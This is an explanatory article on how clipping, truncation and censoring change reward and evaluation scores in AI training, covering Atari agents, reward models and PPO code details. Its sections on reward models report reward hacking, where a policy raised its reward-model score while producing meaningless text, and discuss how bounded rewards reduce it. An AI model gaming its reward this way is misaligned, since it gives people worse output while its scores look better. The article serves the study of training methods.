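# Clipping, truncation and censoring of scores in AI reward and evaluation pipelines

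## What do clipping, truncation and censoring do to a set of scores?

Developers assign numbers to the outputs of AI systems. During training, the number is a reward, which an algorithm uses to make some outputs more likely and others less likely. During evaluation, it is a score, which people use to compare systems or to judge whether one is ready for some purpose. Both pass through several stages of software before they reach a training update or a chart, and some stages alter them. One stage may lower every value above 1 to 1. Another may discard responses whose score falls outside a range, or stop a run before the system has finished its answer.

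Clipping replaces every score beyond a bound with the bound itself. Truncation removes every item outside a range from the data. Censoring leaves an item in the data, but all anyone knows of its value is that it lies beyond some point. Statisticians first developed the theory of truncation and censoring for data such as survival times and insurance claims. Each step changes the distribution of scores differently, and someone who doesn't know about the step may mistake its effect for a property of the model.

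### From model output to recorded score

In reinforcement learning, or training by reward, the language model being trained is called a policy. *Definitions*, an appendix to the RLHF Book, an online textbook on training from human feedback, defines a policy as a probability distribution over the possible completions of a prompt, and a reward as a single number for how desirable an action or state is. When the policy answers a mathematics question during training, it writes its response token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) until it produces an end marker or reaches a maximum length. That limit is the earliest point at which the score can change, because a response cut off before its answer will usually be scored as wrong.

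A grader then assigns the raw score, which is the score before any later step changes it. For questions with a checkable answer, the grader is often an automatic verifier, a program that compares the model's answer with the correct one. In *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, the verifier returns 1 for an equivalent answer and −1 for anything else. Where quality is a matter of judgement, developers use a reward model, a neural network trained to predict human preferences that outputs one number per response. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 3* explains that the same training algorithms work with either source of reward.

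A rubric is a list of criteria, each worth positive or negative points that the pipeline sums into one score. The grader that checks the criteria is often another language model. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses a simple version in which the grader marks each of m criteria as passed or failed, and the reward is the fraction passed.

These graders already have different scales. A verifier like the one in *DAPO* returns one of two values, a rubric fraction runs from 0 to 1, and a reward model's output generally has no fixed limits.

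The next steps depend on the software. In OpenRLHF, an open-source library for reinforcement learning with language models, a custom reward function returns three things, according to the library's *RL Training Guide*: "rewards", which are used in the training calculation; "scores", which a filter uses to decide which samples to keep; and "extra_logs", which appear on monitoring charts. Before the training calculation, the library clips the rewards to a range, by default −10 to 10. It can also rescale them by a running mean and standard deviation, subtract a penalty for length, or replace the reward of an unfinished response with a fixed value such as −0.5. If the user turns on the filter, it drops samples whose scores fall outside a chosen range. A response can therefore have one value on the chart and another in training. In the guide's own example the two values are the same, because the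 function returns the same 0 or 1 for all three purposes and both numbers are well within the clipping range. Clipping changes the data only if some raw scores fall outside that range, which depends on the grader.

The reward still does not enter the training update directly. The algorithm first turns it into an advantage, which measures how much better the response scored than some baseline. A positive advantage makes the response more probable and a negative one makes it less probable, in proportion to its size. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm from 2017, estimates the baseline with a second network called the value function. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without that network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares them with each other:

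advantage of response i = (reward of i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose a group of four responses has rewards 1, 1, 1 and −1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so each correct response gets an advantage of about 0.58 and the wrong one gets about −1.73. Changing one reward shifts the mean and the standard deviation, which changes the advantages of the whole group.

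An evaluation has fewer steps. The grader scores each item, then the software may cap or drop some of the scores and averages the scores that remain. The order of these operations matters a good deal, as the worked example below shows.

### Definitions and formulas

Let x be a raw score, a a lower bound and b an upper bound. Clipping produces

y = min(max(x, a), b)

Clipping leaves a score between a and b unchanged, raises a score below a to a, and lowers a score above b to b. PyTorch's *RewardClipping* transform does this to rewards, using a minimum and maximum chosen by the user. *Can LLMs Guide Their Own Exploration?* (2025) describes a method that rewards a model for exploring. The method starts with a basic reward of 1 or −1, scales it by an extra factor, and clips the result to between −3 and 3.

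A clip can also limit scores on only one side. *LongR* (2026) trains models to reason over long documents, using a reward whose formula keeps it at or below 1 but sets no lower limit. One variant replaces every value below −1 with −1. In a single comparison, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 36.98% on a long-document benchmark with this clip and 36.23% without it.

To see what clipping does to a whole distribution, write F(x) for the probability that a raw score is at most x, and f(x) for its density, the height of a smooth histogram. Between the bounds the density stays exactly as it was. All the probability that lay outside moves onto the bounds:

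P(Y = a) = P(X ≤ a)

P(Y = b) = P(X ≥ b)

Each of these is a point mass, a single value that a non-zero share of the scores take. It looks like a spike in a histogram.

Truncation to the same range gives a different result. The scores outside are gone, and those that remain must again add up to 100%, so the density inside grows by a constant factor:

density after truncation = f(x) / (F(b) − F(a)) for x between a and b, and 0 elsewhere

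The density continues up to the bound at its usual height, or slightly higher, and then drops to zero in one step, without a spike at the bound.

Censoring also requires an indicator. *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), an open textbook on insurance statistics, represents data censored from above at a point C as the value min(X, C) and an indicator that is 1 if X ≥ C and 0 otherwise. A standard example is a patient who is still alive when a medical study ends. The patient keeps a row in the table, and the researchers know that the survival time exceeds the length of the study. The textbook's example of truncation from above is the distance to a star, where a star too far away to see has no row. *Gaussian Mean Testing under Truncation* (2025) emphasizes that under censoring the observer detects the event but lacks its value, whereas under truncation the observer does not even know how many events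 are missing.

Clipping and censoring both record min(X, C), but they differ in what the person using the data knows. Someone who knows that scores were capped at 1 can treat a recorded 1 as censored, meaning "1 or more", while someone who doesn't will read it as a measurement of 1. If the raw scores are continuous, a flag marking clipped scores is redundant, because a raw score almost never equals the bound exactly, so a score recorded at the bound was almost certainly clipped. Rubric totals need the flag, because without it a response that earned exactly full marks looks the same as one that earned more. Truncated data become censored if the filter logs how many scores it dropped beyond each bound, because each dropped score is then known to lie beyond a bound.

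### One set of scores, clipped and truncated

Suppose a grader's raw scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ = 0.70 and standard deviation σ = 0.20, and the pipeline has an upper bound of b = 1. The grader can award more than 1, perhaps through bonus points. The calculation omits a lower bound at 0 because only about 2 raw scores in 10,000 fall below it.

The bound lies β = (1 − 0.70) / 0.20 = 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Let Φ be the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution and φ its density. From standard tables, Φ(1.5) = 0.9332 and φ(1.5) = 0.1295. The share of raw scores above 1 is therefore 1 − 0.9332 = 0.0668, or 6.7%.

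Both means need one integral, the contribution of the scores below the bound. Substituting x = μ + σz, and using the fact that the integral of zφ(z) up to β equals −φ(β), gives

contribution below the bound = μΦ(β) − σφ(β) = 0.70 × 0.9332 − 0.20 × 0.1295 = 0.6273

If the pipeline clips, the remaining 6.7% of the scores stay in the data with the value 1 and add their share:

mean after clipping = 0.6273 + 1 × 0.0668 = 0.694

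Raw scores above 1 average 1.088, so clipping them to 1 lowers them by 0.088 on average. They make up 6.7% of the data, so the overall mean falls by 0.088 × 0.067, or about 0.006, which matches the earlier figure.

If the pipeline truncates, the scores above 1 add nothing, and the mean runs over the 93.3% that are left:

mean after truncation = 0.6273 / 0.9332 = μ − σφ(β)/Φ(β) = 0.672

The loss is almost five times as large as under clipping, although both steps act on the same scores at the same bound. A clipped response still counts as a good one. A dropped response does not count at all, and here the dropped responses were the best. The expected results for 10,000 raw scores are these:

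| | Raw | Clipped at 1 | Truncated at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores in the data | 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,332 |
| Scores from 0.99 to just under 1 | 67 | 67 | 67 |
| Scores at exactly 1 | 0 | 668 | 0 |
| Scores above 1 | 668 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.700 | 0.694 | 0.672 |
| Median | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.683 |
| Standard deviation | 0.200 | 0.189 | 0.176 |

Clipping does not change the median because it keeps the scores in the same order, apart from ties at the bound. Truncation removes the 668 highest scores, which lowers the median.

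The error of 0.006 grows as the model improves. If a later version has raw scores with mean 0.90 and the same spread, 31% of them exceed 1, the clipped mean is 0.860 and the truncated mean is 0.798. The true gain of 0.20 then appears as 0.166 after clipping and 0.126 after truncation, so on a chart of either series, progress would seem to slow as the model approaches the top of the scale.

Where the step occurs in the pipeline matters as much as its bound. If the software averages 100 raw scores and then caps the average at 1, the cap has no effect. The average has a standard deviation of 0.02, so the bound is fifteen standard deviations above the mean, and the reported mean stays at about 0.70. "Scores capped at 1" could describe either this configuration or one that caps each score before averaging.

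### Steps with similar names

Machine-learning code clips several quantities besides scores, so "we use clipping" is ambiguous in a paper unless the quantity is named. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) lists reward clipping, usually to [−5, 5] or [−10, 10], among the operations in OpenAI's standard PPO code, which also clips the value function's estimates, the agent's observations and the gradient. OpenRLHF's *Common CLI Options* has separate clipping settings for the reward, the policy's probability ratio, the value estimate and the gradient.

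The best known is the ratio clip, which gives PPO its characteristic objective. After an update the policy assigns a new probability to each token it wrote. Divide that by the old probability and the result is a ratio ρ, which starts at 1. With A for the advantage and ε for a small number, often 0.2, PPO maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

If A = 1 and the ratio has risen to 1.5, the two terms are 1.5 and 1.2. The minimum is 1.2, a constant, so training stops pushing this token's probability up. If A = −1 at the same ratio, the terms are −1.5 and −1.2. The minimum is the unclipped −1.5, so training keeps pushing the probability down. *DAPO* calculates that a token with a probability of 1% can rise to 1.2% before the upper limit stops the push, so it raises the upper ε to 0.28. The ratio clip does not change the reward behind A. Unlike a reward clip, which keeps the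 reward within its limits, it also doesn't keep the ratio within its limits. Engstrom and colleagues trained agents on a simulated walking task and found that the largest ratios kept exceeding the limit, because the clip removes the push but does not pull the ratio back. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that the clip also affects entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's outputs are, with the lower limit increasing it and the upper limit decreasing it.

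Gradient clipping comes later still and acts on the gradient, the list of proposed changes to the model's parameters. If the gradient's norm, or overall size, exceeds a limit (0.5 in the PPO code that Engstrom and colleagues examined), the software multiplies every entry by the same factor to bring the norm down to that limit. A gradient with a norm of 2 would shrink to a quarter of its size and keep its direction. *Towards Better Training Signal* (2026) describes a method that clips the advantage, which is computed from the reward and used to compute the gradient. Clipping the advantage changes what the model learns from a score, but the log still records the score the grader gave.

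"Truncated" is more confusing, because it has at least two other uses in the same pipelines. OpenRLHF offers truncated importance sampling (TIS), which corrects for small differences between the software that generates text and the software that trains on it. By default, TIS forces a ratio of probabilities into the range from 0.5 to 5, which is clipping in statistical terms. Its alternative, ICEPOP, sets every coefficient outside the range to zero, which is closer to truncation.

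The other use concerns text. Many papers, including *DAPO*, call a response "truncated" if it ran into the token limit, which is 20,480 tokens in that system. "Cut-off response" is a safer name, since the response normally stays in the data and so isn't truncated in the statistical sense. Its length is censored, because the log shows min(length, limit) and generation software usually records whether the limit was the reason for stopping. The score that the finished response would have earned is unknown and, unlike the full length, may be higher or lower than the recorded value.

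### What a spike or an edge can suggest

In a histogram of the clipped scores from the earlier example, with bins 0.01 wide, the last bin below 1 holds 67 scores and the value 1 holds 668. The raw scores were smooth around 1, so the entire spike came from a call to min(). If 1 were also the mark at which an evaluation counts a response as fully acceptable, an analyst who saw only the clipped scores might reasonably suspect that someone had trained the model to reach the mark and no further, or had selected its outputs until they reached it. Training that rewards clearing a threshold does push scores towards it, and a pile-up at a pass mark is a familiar reason for suspicion in other fields too.

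Truncated scores can mislead an analyst in a different way. Here the histogram stops at 1, with 67 scores in the last bin and none above it. An analyst could take this for the limit of the model's ability, when the best 668 responses have been removed from the data. If the filter instead removes everything below a pass mark, the same kind of edge makes it look as if the model never fails. Statistical tests can detect spikes and edges, and other methods can estimate part of what lay beyond a bound, but detecting a spike does not identify its cause.

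Besides optimisation and code that alters scores, a third source of spikes is the scale's own upper limit. Suppose a model is scored on a rubric like *RubricArmor*'s with five criteria, and passes each one independently with probability 0.7. The rewards then have a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.205, almost the same as in the normal example. But 17% of the responses (0.7⁵ = 0.168) pass all five criteria and score exactly 1, the highest possible score, which is more than twice the share that clipping produced.

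Here the rest of the histogram gives a hint, because five criteria allow only six possible scores and each of them is a spike. The tallest, at 0.8, has 36% of the responses. With many criteria of unequal weight the hint would be weaker, and criteria that tend to pass or fail together would further raise the share at 1. A single reward can have both kinds of limit. The formula for the reward in *LongR* allows nothing above 1, and in the clipped variant an added max() raises anything below −1 to −1.

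## What does a system learn differently when its reward is clipped?

A system trained on clipped rewards learns to maximise their total, which can lead to different behaviour than maximising the raw total would. The classic example is an agent that plays Atari 2600 video games. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) presented a DeepMind neural network that learned seven of these games from the pixels on the screen, with no adjustment between games. The team's 2015 version, the deep Q-network (DQN), played a much more varied set.

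An Atari agent's reward at each frame is the change in the game's score, and the size of these changes varies widely between games. A point in Pong is worth 1, while a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600. DQN clipped every reward to between −1 and 1. Since Atari scores change by whole numbers, the agent only received 1, 0 or −1.

### Why DQN clipped, and what it cost

*Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that the clip made it easier to find one step size for the whole set of games. The step size, or learning rate, sets how far each update moves the network's parameters. DQN's network estimates the value of an action, meaning the sum of the rewards that will follow it, with later rewards counting for less. After each move, training pulls the estimate towards a target:

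target = reward + γ × estimated value of the best next action

Here γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1. The update is proportional to the gap between the estimate and the target, and this gap grows with the size of the rewards. A step size that suits Pong is therefore far too large for a game that awards hundreds of points at a time.

The problem is worse in the lower layers of the network. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues show in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) that doubling the targets quadruples the updates there, because both the error and the weights of the top layer grow with the targets. They trained Double DQN, an improved version of DQN, on 57 Atari games and recorded the typical gradient size in each. Without clipping, the gradient sizes for the middle 95% of games spanned more than six orders of magnitude. With clipping, they still spanned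 almost four, presumably because games also differ in how often they give rewards.

The drawback is that the agent can no longer distinguish large rewards from small ones. Suppose that in the same amount of play, one strategy collects ten rewards of 1 and another collects two rewards of 100. The raw totals are 10 and 200. Clipping each reward at 1 changes the totals to 10 and 2, so the agent learns the first strategy, which earns a twentieth as many points as the second. More training doesn't help, because the first strategy earns more clipped reward.

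When every reward is at least 1, a clip at 1 turns the total into a count. Let the first strategy collect n₁ rewards of size s₁ and the second n₂ rewards of size s₂, with n₁ the larger number. The clipped totals favour the first strategy. The raw totals favour the second if

s₂ / s₁ > n₁ / n₂

In the example, the reward sizes differ by a factor of 100 and the counts by a factor of 5, so clipping reverses the ranking. Clipping cannot reverse the ranking in Pong because all rewards there have the same size.

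In Ms. Pac-Man, according to van Hasselt and colleagues, a pellet is worth 25 points and a ghost at least 100, but clipping turns both rewards into 1. Their agent trained on clipped rewards pursued ghosts no more than pellets.

### Removing the clip

Van Hasselt and colleagues wanted to keep one step size for all games while training the agent on unclipped rewards. Their method, Pop-Art, keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the targets and trains the network on (target − μ) / σ. Targets from every game then have about the same scale, however large the game's rewards are, and a reward of 100 still counts a hundred times as much as a reward of 1.

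A running scale has a side effect. When μ and σ change, every value the network has already learned changes with them, including the correct ones. Pop-Art cancels this by adjusting the last layer at the same moment. If that layer computes wh + b from its input h, the new weight and offset are

w_new = (σ / σ_new) × w

b_new = (σb + μ − μ_new) / σ_new

Substituting these into σ_new(w_new h + b_new) + μ_new gives σ(wh + b) + μ, the same output as before. When Pop-Art replaced the clip, the gradients in 95% of the games fell within two orders of magnitude, roughly between 1 and 20.

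The effect on game scores was mixed. Unclipped Double DQN with Pop-Art did at least as well as the clipped agent on 32 of the 57 games. The median difference in normalised score was +0.4% and the mean difference was +34%, so the typical game hardly changed while a few improved a lot. Scores rose sharply in some games, such as Centipede and Gopher, and fell sharply in others, such as Video Pinball and Star Gunner. In Ms. Pac-Man, the unclipped agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher.

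In Time Pilot, by contrast, the agent trained on clipped rewards ended with more points than the agent trained on true rewards. The agent with true rewards learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which brings many points and opens the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to the discount factor of 0.99, which made both agents disregard rewards more than a dozen or so seconds away. Over that short horizon, the true rewards favoured a plan that was worse over a whole game, and clipping happened to keep the agent from learning it.

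Later work also found mixed results. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) describes a single agent trained on all 57 games at once, which makes differences in reward scale harder to handle. With Pop-Art's adaptive scaling, the agent's median score was 110% with clipped rewards and 101% without, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human's score. Without Pop-Art, the same kind of agent barely reached 60% with clipping and stayed near 0% without it. Adaptive scaling therefore removed most of the need for clipping, though the agent still scored higher with clipped rewards.

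Pop-Art also does not suit every training set-up. In *Observe and Look Further* (2018), it did significantly worse than the paper's own method, possibly because training included highly rewarding states from the start, before Pop-Art's running statistics had adapted. The paper's method leaves the rewards unchanged and applies a function to the estimated values that compresses large numbers more than small ones. By 2021 this was the dominant way to train Atari agents on unclipped rewards, according to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning*.

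Sullivan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*, tested whether newer methods could replace the clip in PPO. DreamerV3 is an agent that learns partly from imagined experience, and it had reached strong results on many tasks with one set of hyperparameters. Sullivan and colleagues took five of its stabilising methods, added them to a well-tested PPO implementation and ran the 57 Atari games with and without reward clipping. The most important of the five was symlog, which trains the value function on

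symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1)

The highest possible Atari scores range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball. Symlog converts these to 2.4 and 18.3, which reduces the ratio between them from 8.9 million to less than 8. Because the software converts the value function's outputs back to the original scale, symlog makes large values easier to learn without changing which behaviour earns the most reward.

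The five methods made little difference to PPO's performance when rewards were clipped. Without clipping, PPO with the methods recovered most of clipped PPO's performance but still scored slightly lower. Symlog accounted for most of the recovery. When Sullivan and colleagues removed the methods one at a time, only removing symlog hurt performance on Atari. They concluded that reward clipping is "a simple and strong baseline that is hard to beat".

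The Atari results depend on how Atari games award points, so they don't support a general recommendation to clip rewards. Sullivan and colleagues point out that clipping gives all nonzero rewards equal weight, which makes the useful signals more frequent. In many games, an agent that collects more rewards also collects more points. Van Hasselt and colleagues call clipping a good heuristic for Atari that does not generalise, because it builds in the assumption that counting rewards is about as good as adding them up.

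### Capping a score that may be wrong

An Atari player is supposed to maximise the game score, so clipping it discards correct information. A reward model's score only predicts what people prefer, and very high scores are often the least reliable. If training pushes the policy towards those scores, the policy may learn to produce bad responses that score well, a failure known as reward hacking. Bounding the reward can then improve the result by removing the incentive to raise the score above the bound.

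Most reward models have no bound of their own because of the way developers train them. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, the probability that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 is

P = sigmoid(r₁ − r₂), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Training adjusts the scores r until these probabilities fit a set of human choices. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 100 to every score would fit the choices equally well. The offset between prompts is also arbitrary, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. A fixed ceiling of 5 may therefore clip many responses to one prompt and none to another.

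Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested such a ceiling. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small open language model, with PPO on about 33,000 examples of general instructions. Their reward model picked the preferred response in about 70% of test pairs, which left many errors for the trained model to exploit. During training they tracked the reward model's score and the win rate. The win rate is the share of test prompts for which another language model, DeepSeek-V3, preferred the trained model's response to one from the model before reinforcement learning.

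The policy's score kept rising during training on raw rewards while its win rate fell. One policy trained this way answered a request for slides about chips in aerospace with a meaningless string of technical and poetic words. Replacing the reward r with min(r, 5.0) reduced this reward hacking, and lower ceilings reduced it more. A stronger KL penalty, which discourages the policy from drifting away from the model it started from, had a similar effect. The two mechanisms are related because once every response to a prompt reaches the ceiling, the rewards are equal and only the KL penalty distinguishes the responses.

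Fu and colleagues reported the ceiling test as training curves, without final figures, and left it out of their benchmark comparison. Of the other transformations they did compare, these four are the most relevant. The win rates are from AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following that corrects for response length. The model before reinforcement learning has a win rate of 50% by definition and an average response length of 899.

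| Reward used in PPO | Win rate after one epoch | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Clipped to running mean ± one standard deviation | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Rescaled to 0–1 by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| Sigmoid of score minus reference score | 70.8% | 1,207 |

The clip in the second row failed completely. A likely reason is that its bounds move. Unlike a fixed ceiling of 5, its upper bound rises with the running mean as the policy finds higher-scoring responses, so the reward has no overall limit.

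The sigmoid in the last row is Fu and colleagues' own method, Preference as Reward (PAR). It subtracts the score of a reference response to the same prompt, which cancels the arbitrary offset, and applies the sigmoid to the difference. The result is the reward model's estimate of how likely a person is to prefer the new response. Raising the difference from 0 to 2 raises the reward from 0.50 to 0.88, while going from 4 to 6 adds only 0.016, so early improvements raise the reward much more than late ones. PAR averages over ten reference responses by default, but one worked about as well. Without any reference, the same sigmoid did substantially worse.

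Another measurement, by Fu and colleagues, suggests where the flattening should begin. They compared the reward model's preference probability with the win rate that DeepSeek-V3 measured. The two moved together up to a probability of about 0.8, then diverged. A sigmoid reaches 0.8 at a score difference of ln 4, or about 1.4, so in this set-up scores were poor evidence of quality once a response scored more than about 1.4 points above the reference. The sigmoid's slope there is still 0.16, so it weakens the incentive to raise the score further without removing it.

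PAR's benefit depends on the training algorithm and the model. In a second set of experiments, on dialogues about helpfulness, Fu and colleagues compared PAR only with raw rewards. With PPO and the larger Gemma2-9B, the win rate fell to zero with raw rewards but stayed stable with PAR. With GRPO the differences were smaller. On Llama3.1-8B the win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 with raw rewards and ended near 0.62 with PAR. On Qwen3-4B-Base raw rewards finished slightly ahead, at 0.84 against 0.81. Across the study, PAR did little to improve the best checkpoint of a run. It mainly delayed the policy's deterioration, which gives developers more time to stop training.

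The win rates in the second set are based on GPT-5-nano's judgments, which two authors checked by labelling 200 comparisons. Each agreed with the model on about 75%, slightly below their agreement with each other (78%). The judge is noisy, but it's hard to see how noise of that size could produce a collapse to zero.

Fu and colleagues think that bounded rewards help mainly by stabilising PPO's value function, which GRPO doesn't have. They prove that if each reward is between −1 and 1, the variance of the total discounted reward is at most 1 / (1 − γ)². Their first experiments used γ = 0.999, which makes that limit a million, too loose to explain the benefit by itself. The better evidence is that the value function's error was smaller and steadier with PAR, and that GRPO gained less from PAR than PPO did.

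### When the reward model is good enough

If a bound helps because high scores are unreliable, it should help less with a better reward model. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this. The team, at NVIDIA, trained reasoning models with reward models of several sizes and used three techniques to keep training from collapsing. The first is a KL penalty. The second averages the loss within each response before averaging over responses, which discourages responses from growing longer. The third, reward shaping, standardises each reward within its group, as GRPO does for the advantage, and then applies tanh, an S-shaped function that keeps the result between −1 and 1.

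The full set of techniques extended stable training from 350 to 950 steps with a 7-billion-parameter reward model. Wang and colleagues added the techniques in stages, and scores on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, indicate quality at each stage. Style control adjusts these scores for features such as length that can impress a judge without improving the answer.

| Techniques with the 7B reward model | Best step before collapse | ArenaHard | With style control |
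|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 350 | 46.63 | 43.05 |
| KL penalty, loss averaged per response | 550 | 48.71 | 46.60 |
| The same, plus reward shaping | 950 | 50.78 | 45.76 |

Reward shaping came last and kept training stable for another 400 steps. It also raised the ordinary ArenaHard score by two points, but the score with style control fell by almost one, so part of the gain may have come from style. The policy could have used some of the extra steps to exploit the reward model's bias toward long answers.

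With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, the techniques gave no gain. The run with all three scored 90.03 on ArenaHard, and the run without them scored 91.04. The gap was smaller under style control (89.11 against 89.37). Wang and colleagues tested the techniques together here, so the result does not isolate reward shaping. The policy model also differed from the one in the 7B experiments, so reward model size was not the only change. Wang and colleagues recommend the techniques only when training shows signs of instability, which seems a fair reading of the results.

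### A hard clip and a smooth squash

A ceiling and a sigmoid both limit the reward, but they affect the comparison between responses differently. Take a group of four responses in GRPO with rewards 4, 6, 7 and 9. The mean is 6.5 and the standard deviation 1.80. If the pipeline clips at 5, the rewards become 4, 5, 5 and 5, with a mean of 4.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43. A sigmoid centred on a reference response that scored 5 turns them into 0.27, 0.73, 0.88 and 0.98. The advantages are:

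| Raw reward | 4 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage from raw rewards | −1.39 | −0.28 | 0.28 | 1.39 |
| Advantage after clipping at 5 | −1.73 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Advantage after the sigmoid | −1.64 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.98 |

With raw rewards, training makes the second response less likely because its reward is below the group average. After clipping, its reward is above average, and training makes it more likely by the same amount as the best response. The best response loses more than half of its advantage, and training no longer favors a reward of 9 over a reward of 6.

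The clipped advantages match those in the earlier example of three correct answers and one wrong one. For this group, clipping has turned the reward model's continuous scale into a test with a pass mark of 5. A ceiling of 4.1 would give the same four advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which scales up the remaining gap of 0.1. A ceiling of 4 would make all the rewards equal and every advantage zero, so the policy would learn nothing from the group.

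The sigmoid preserves the order of the responses but changes the distances between them, which in this example also flips the sign of the second response, from −0.28 to 0.06. Any transformation that flattens the top of the scale tends to favour middling responses, because it brings the best scores closer to theirs and so lowers the average relative to them.

The methods differ more when all responses score far above the bound. Suppose the rewards are 12, 13, 14 and 15, with the same reference at 5. A ceiling at 5 gives four ties and no update. The sigmoid gives values between 0.9991 and 0.99995, but GRPO divides their small differences from the mean by their small standard deviation and gets advantages of −1.64, 0.05, 0.68 and 0.91. The sigmoid is supposed to weaken the push towards very high scores, but GRPO largely restores that push within a group. This may be another reason why PAR helped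 less with GRPO than with PPO.

In exact arithmetic, a smooth squash crowds the scores in a histogram near its limit instead of leaving a point mass there, but computers round. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in AI training, the largest number below 1 is about 0.996. All four sigmoid values in the last example would round to exactly 1, and the histogram would have a spike there even though the code never clips anything.

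## What do PPO implementations do to the reward that the papers leave out?

The PPO code in OpenAI's baselines library changes the reward before applying the published formulas, which take the reward as given. Engstrom and colleagues listed nine additions in that code that the PPO paper either omitted or mentioned only as side details. Two of them change the reward, first dividing it by a running estimate of its scale and then clipping the result. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022), a detailed reconstruction of OpenAI's code, names Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL among the libraries that closely follow the original.

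The code uses both steps in its settings for simulated robots. For Atari games, it keeps only the sign of each reward, much like DQN's clip. Two papers that used the same PPO library may therefore have trained agents on quite different rewards.

### Dividing by a running scale

The appendix by Engstrom and colleagues gives the scaling as a short algorithm. Let r be the raw reward at step t and γ the discount factor. The code keeps a running sum R in which old rewards fade, starting from zero:

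R(t) = γ × R(t − 1) + r(t)

It adds each new value of R to a set of running statistics and takes their standard deviation, σ(t). It then divides the reward by this deviation and clips:

training reward = clip(r(t) / σ(t), −10, 10)

Some configurations clip the scaled reward at −5 and 5. For example, with γ = 0.99 and raw rewards of 1, 0 and 3, the running sum is 1, then 0.99, then 3.98. The standard deviation of these values is 1.41, so the third reward enters training as 3 / 1.41 = 2.13. When an episode ends, Stable-Baselines3 resets the running sum to zero but keeps the statistics, which the appendix doesn't show.

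Implementations probably use a discounted sum because PPO's value function has to predict one. Dividing by the spread of such sums keeps the value function's targets at a similar size from task to task. R only roughly matches what the value function predicts, because it adds up past rewards rather than future ones.

The code does not subtract the mean, which matters when the agent's behaviour affects how long an episode lasts. Suppose a walking robot receives a reward of 1 for every step it stays upright, and the episode ends when it falls. Subtracting the mean of 1 would turn every reward into 0 and remove the reason to stay upright. Dividing by a positive number preserves each reward's sign and, at any given moment, the ratios between rewards, so only the clipping discards information.

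How often the clip does so depends on the task. If rewards at different steps are independent with standard deviation s, and episodes are long, the variance of R is s² × (1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …), which gives

σ = s / √(1 − γ²)

For γ = 0.99 that is about 7.1 times s. A bound of 10 in scaled units is then 71 standard deviations of the raw reward away from zero, and further if rewards are positively correlated. The clip therefore acts on rare, large rewards and may never act in a task where rewards are frequent and similar. If a task occasionally gives a fixed reward and otherwise gives zero, the same formula puts that reward above the bound only if it comes less than about once in 5,000 steps.

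### A bound that moves

The bound is constant in scaled units, but in raw units it is 10σ, and σ changes during training. An untrained agent usually collects little reward, so σ starts low and rises as the agent improves. The table shows two raw rewards at three points in such a run.

| Running deviation σ | Bound in raw units | Raw reward of 5 trains as | Raw reward of 50 trains as |
|---|---|---|---|
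| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 50 | 1 | 10 |
| 20 | 200 | 0.25 | 2.5 |

Early in this run, the agent gains nothing by choosing a reward of 50 over a reward of 5. Later, the larger reward is worth ten times as much, as it is in the raw rewards. The objective therefore changes during the run even though the configuration stays the same.

The start of training on a task with rare rewards is an extreme case. After n steps without reward, a first reward of B makes the running sums n zeros and one B, with a standard deviation of B√n / (n + 1). Dividing B by this gives (n + 1) / √n, which doesn't depend on B and reaches 10 at about n = 98. After a hundred or so steps without reward, the first reward is therefore clipped to 10 whether its raw value is 1 or 1,000.

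The estimate also lags because its statistics cover all of training so far. If the running sums had a deviation of 0.5 for a million steps and 20 for the next million, with no change in their mean, σ would be about 14 at the end. Gymnasium, a library of reinforcement learning environments, has a similar scaling step. According to its documentation, the scale will be wrong if the policy has changed recently or the scaler is newly created. A developer who resumes an interrupted run without loading the saved statistics gets a different bound from the one at the interruption. Not every implementation clips the reward after scaling it. One version of Gymnasium's scaler has settings for the discount factor and numerical stability but none for a bound.

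A histogram of the training rewards from a whole run still has a sharp spike at 10 even though the bound moves, because every clipped reward equals 10 whatever σ was at the time. Multiplying each clipped reward by σ at its own step gives the bound in raw units at that step. In the run from the table, these products would range from 5 to 200, so the spike would spread out. Stable-Baselines3 makes the raw rewards for the latest step available separately, but they show neither pattern because the software records them before clipping.

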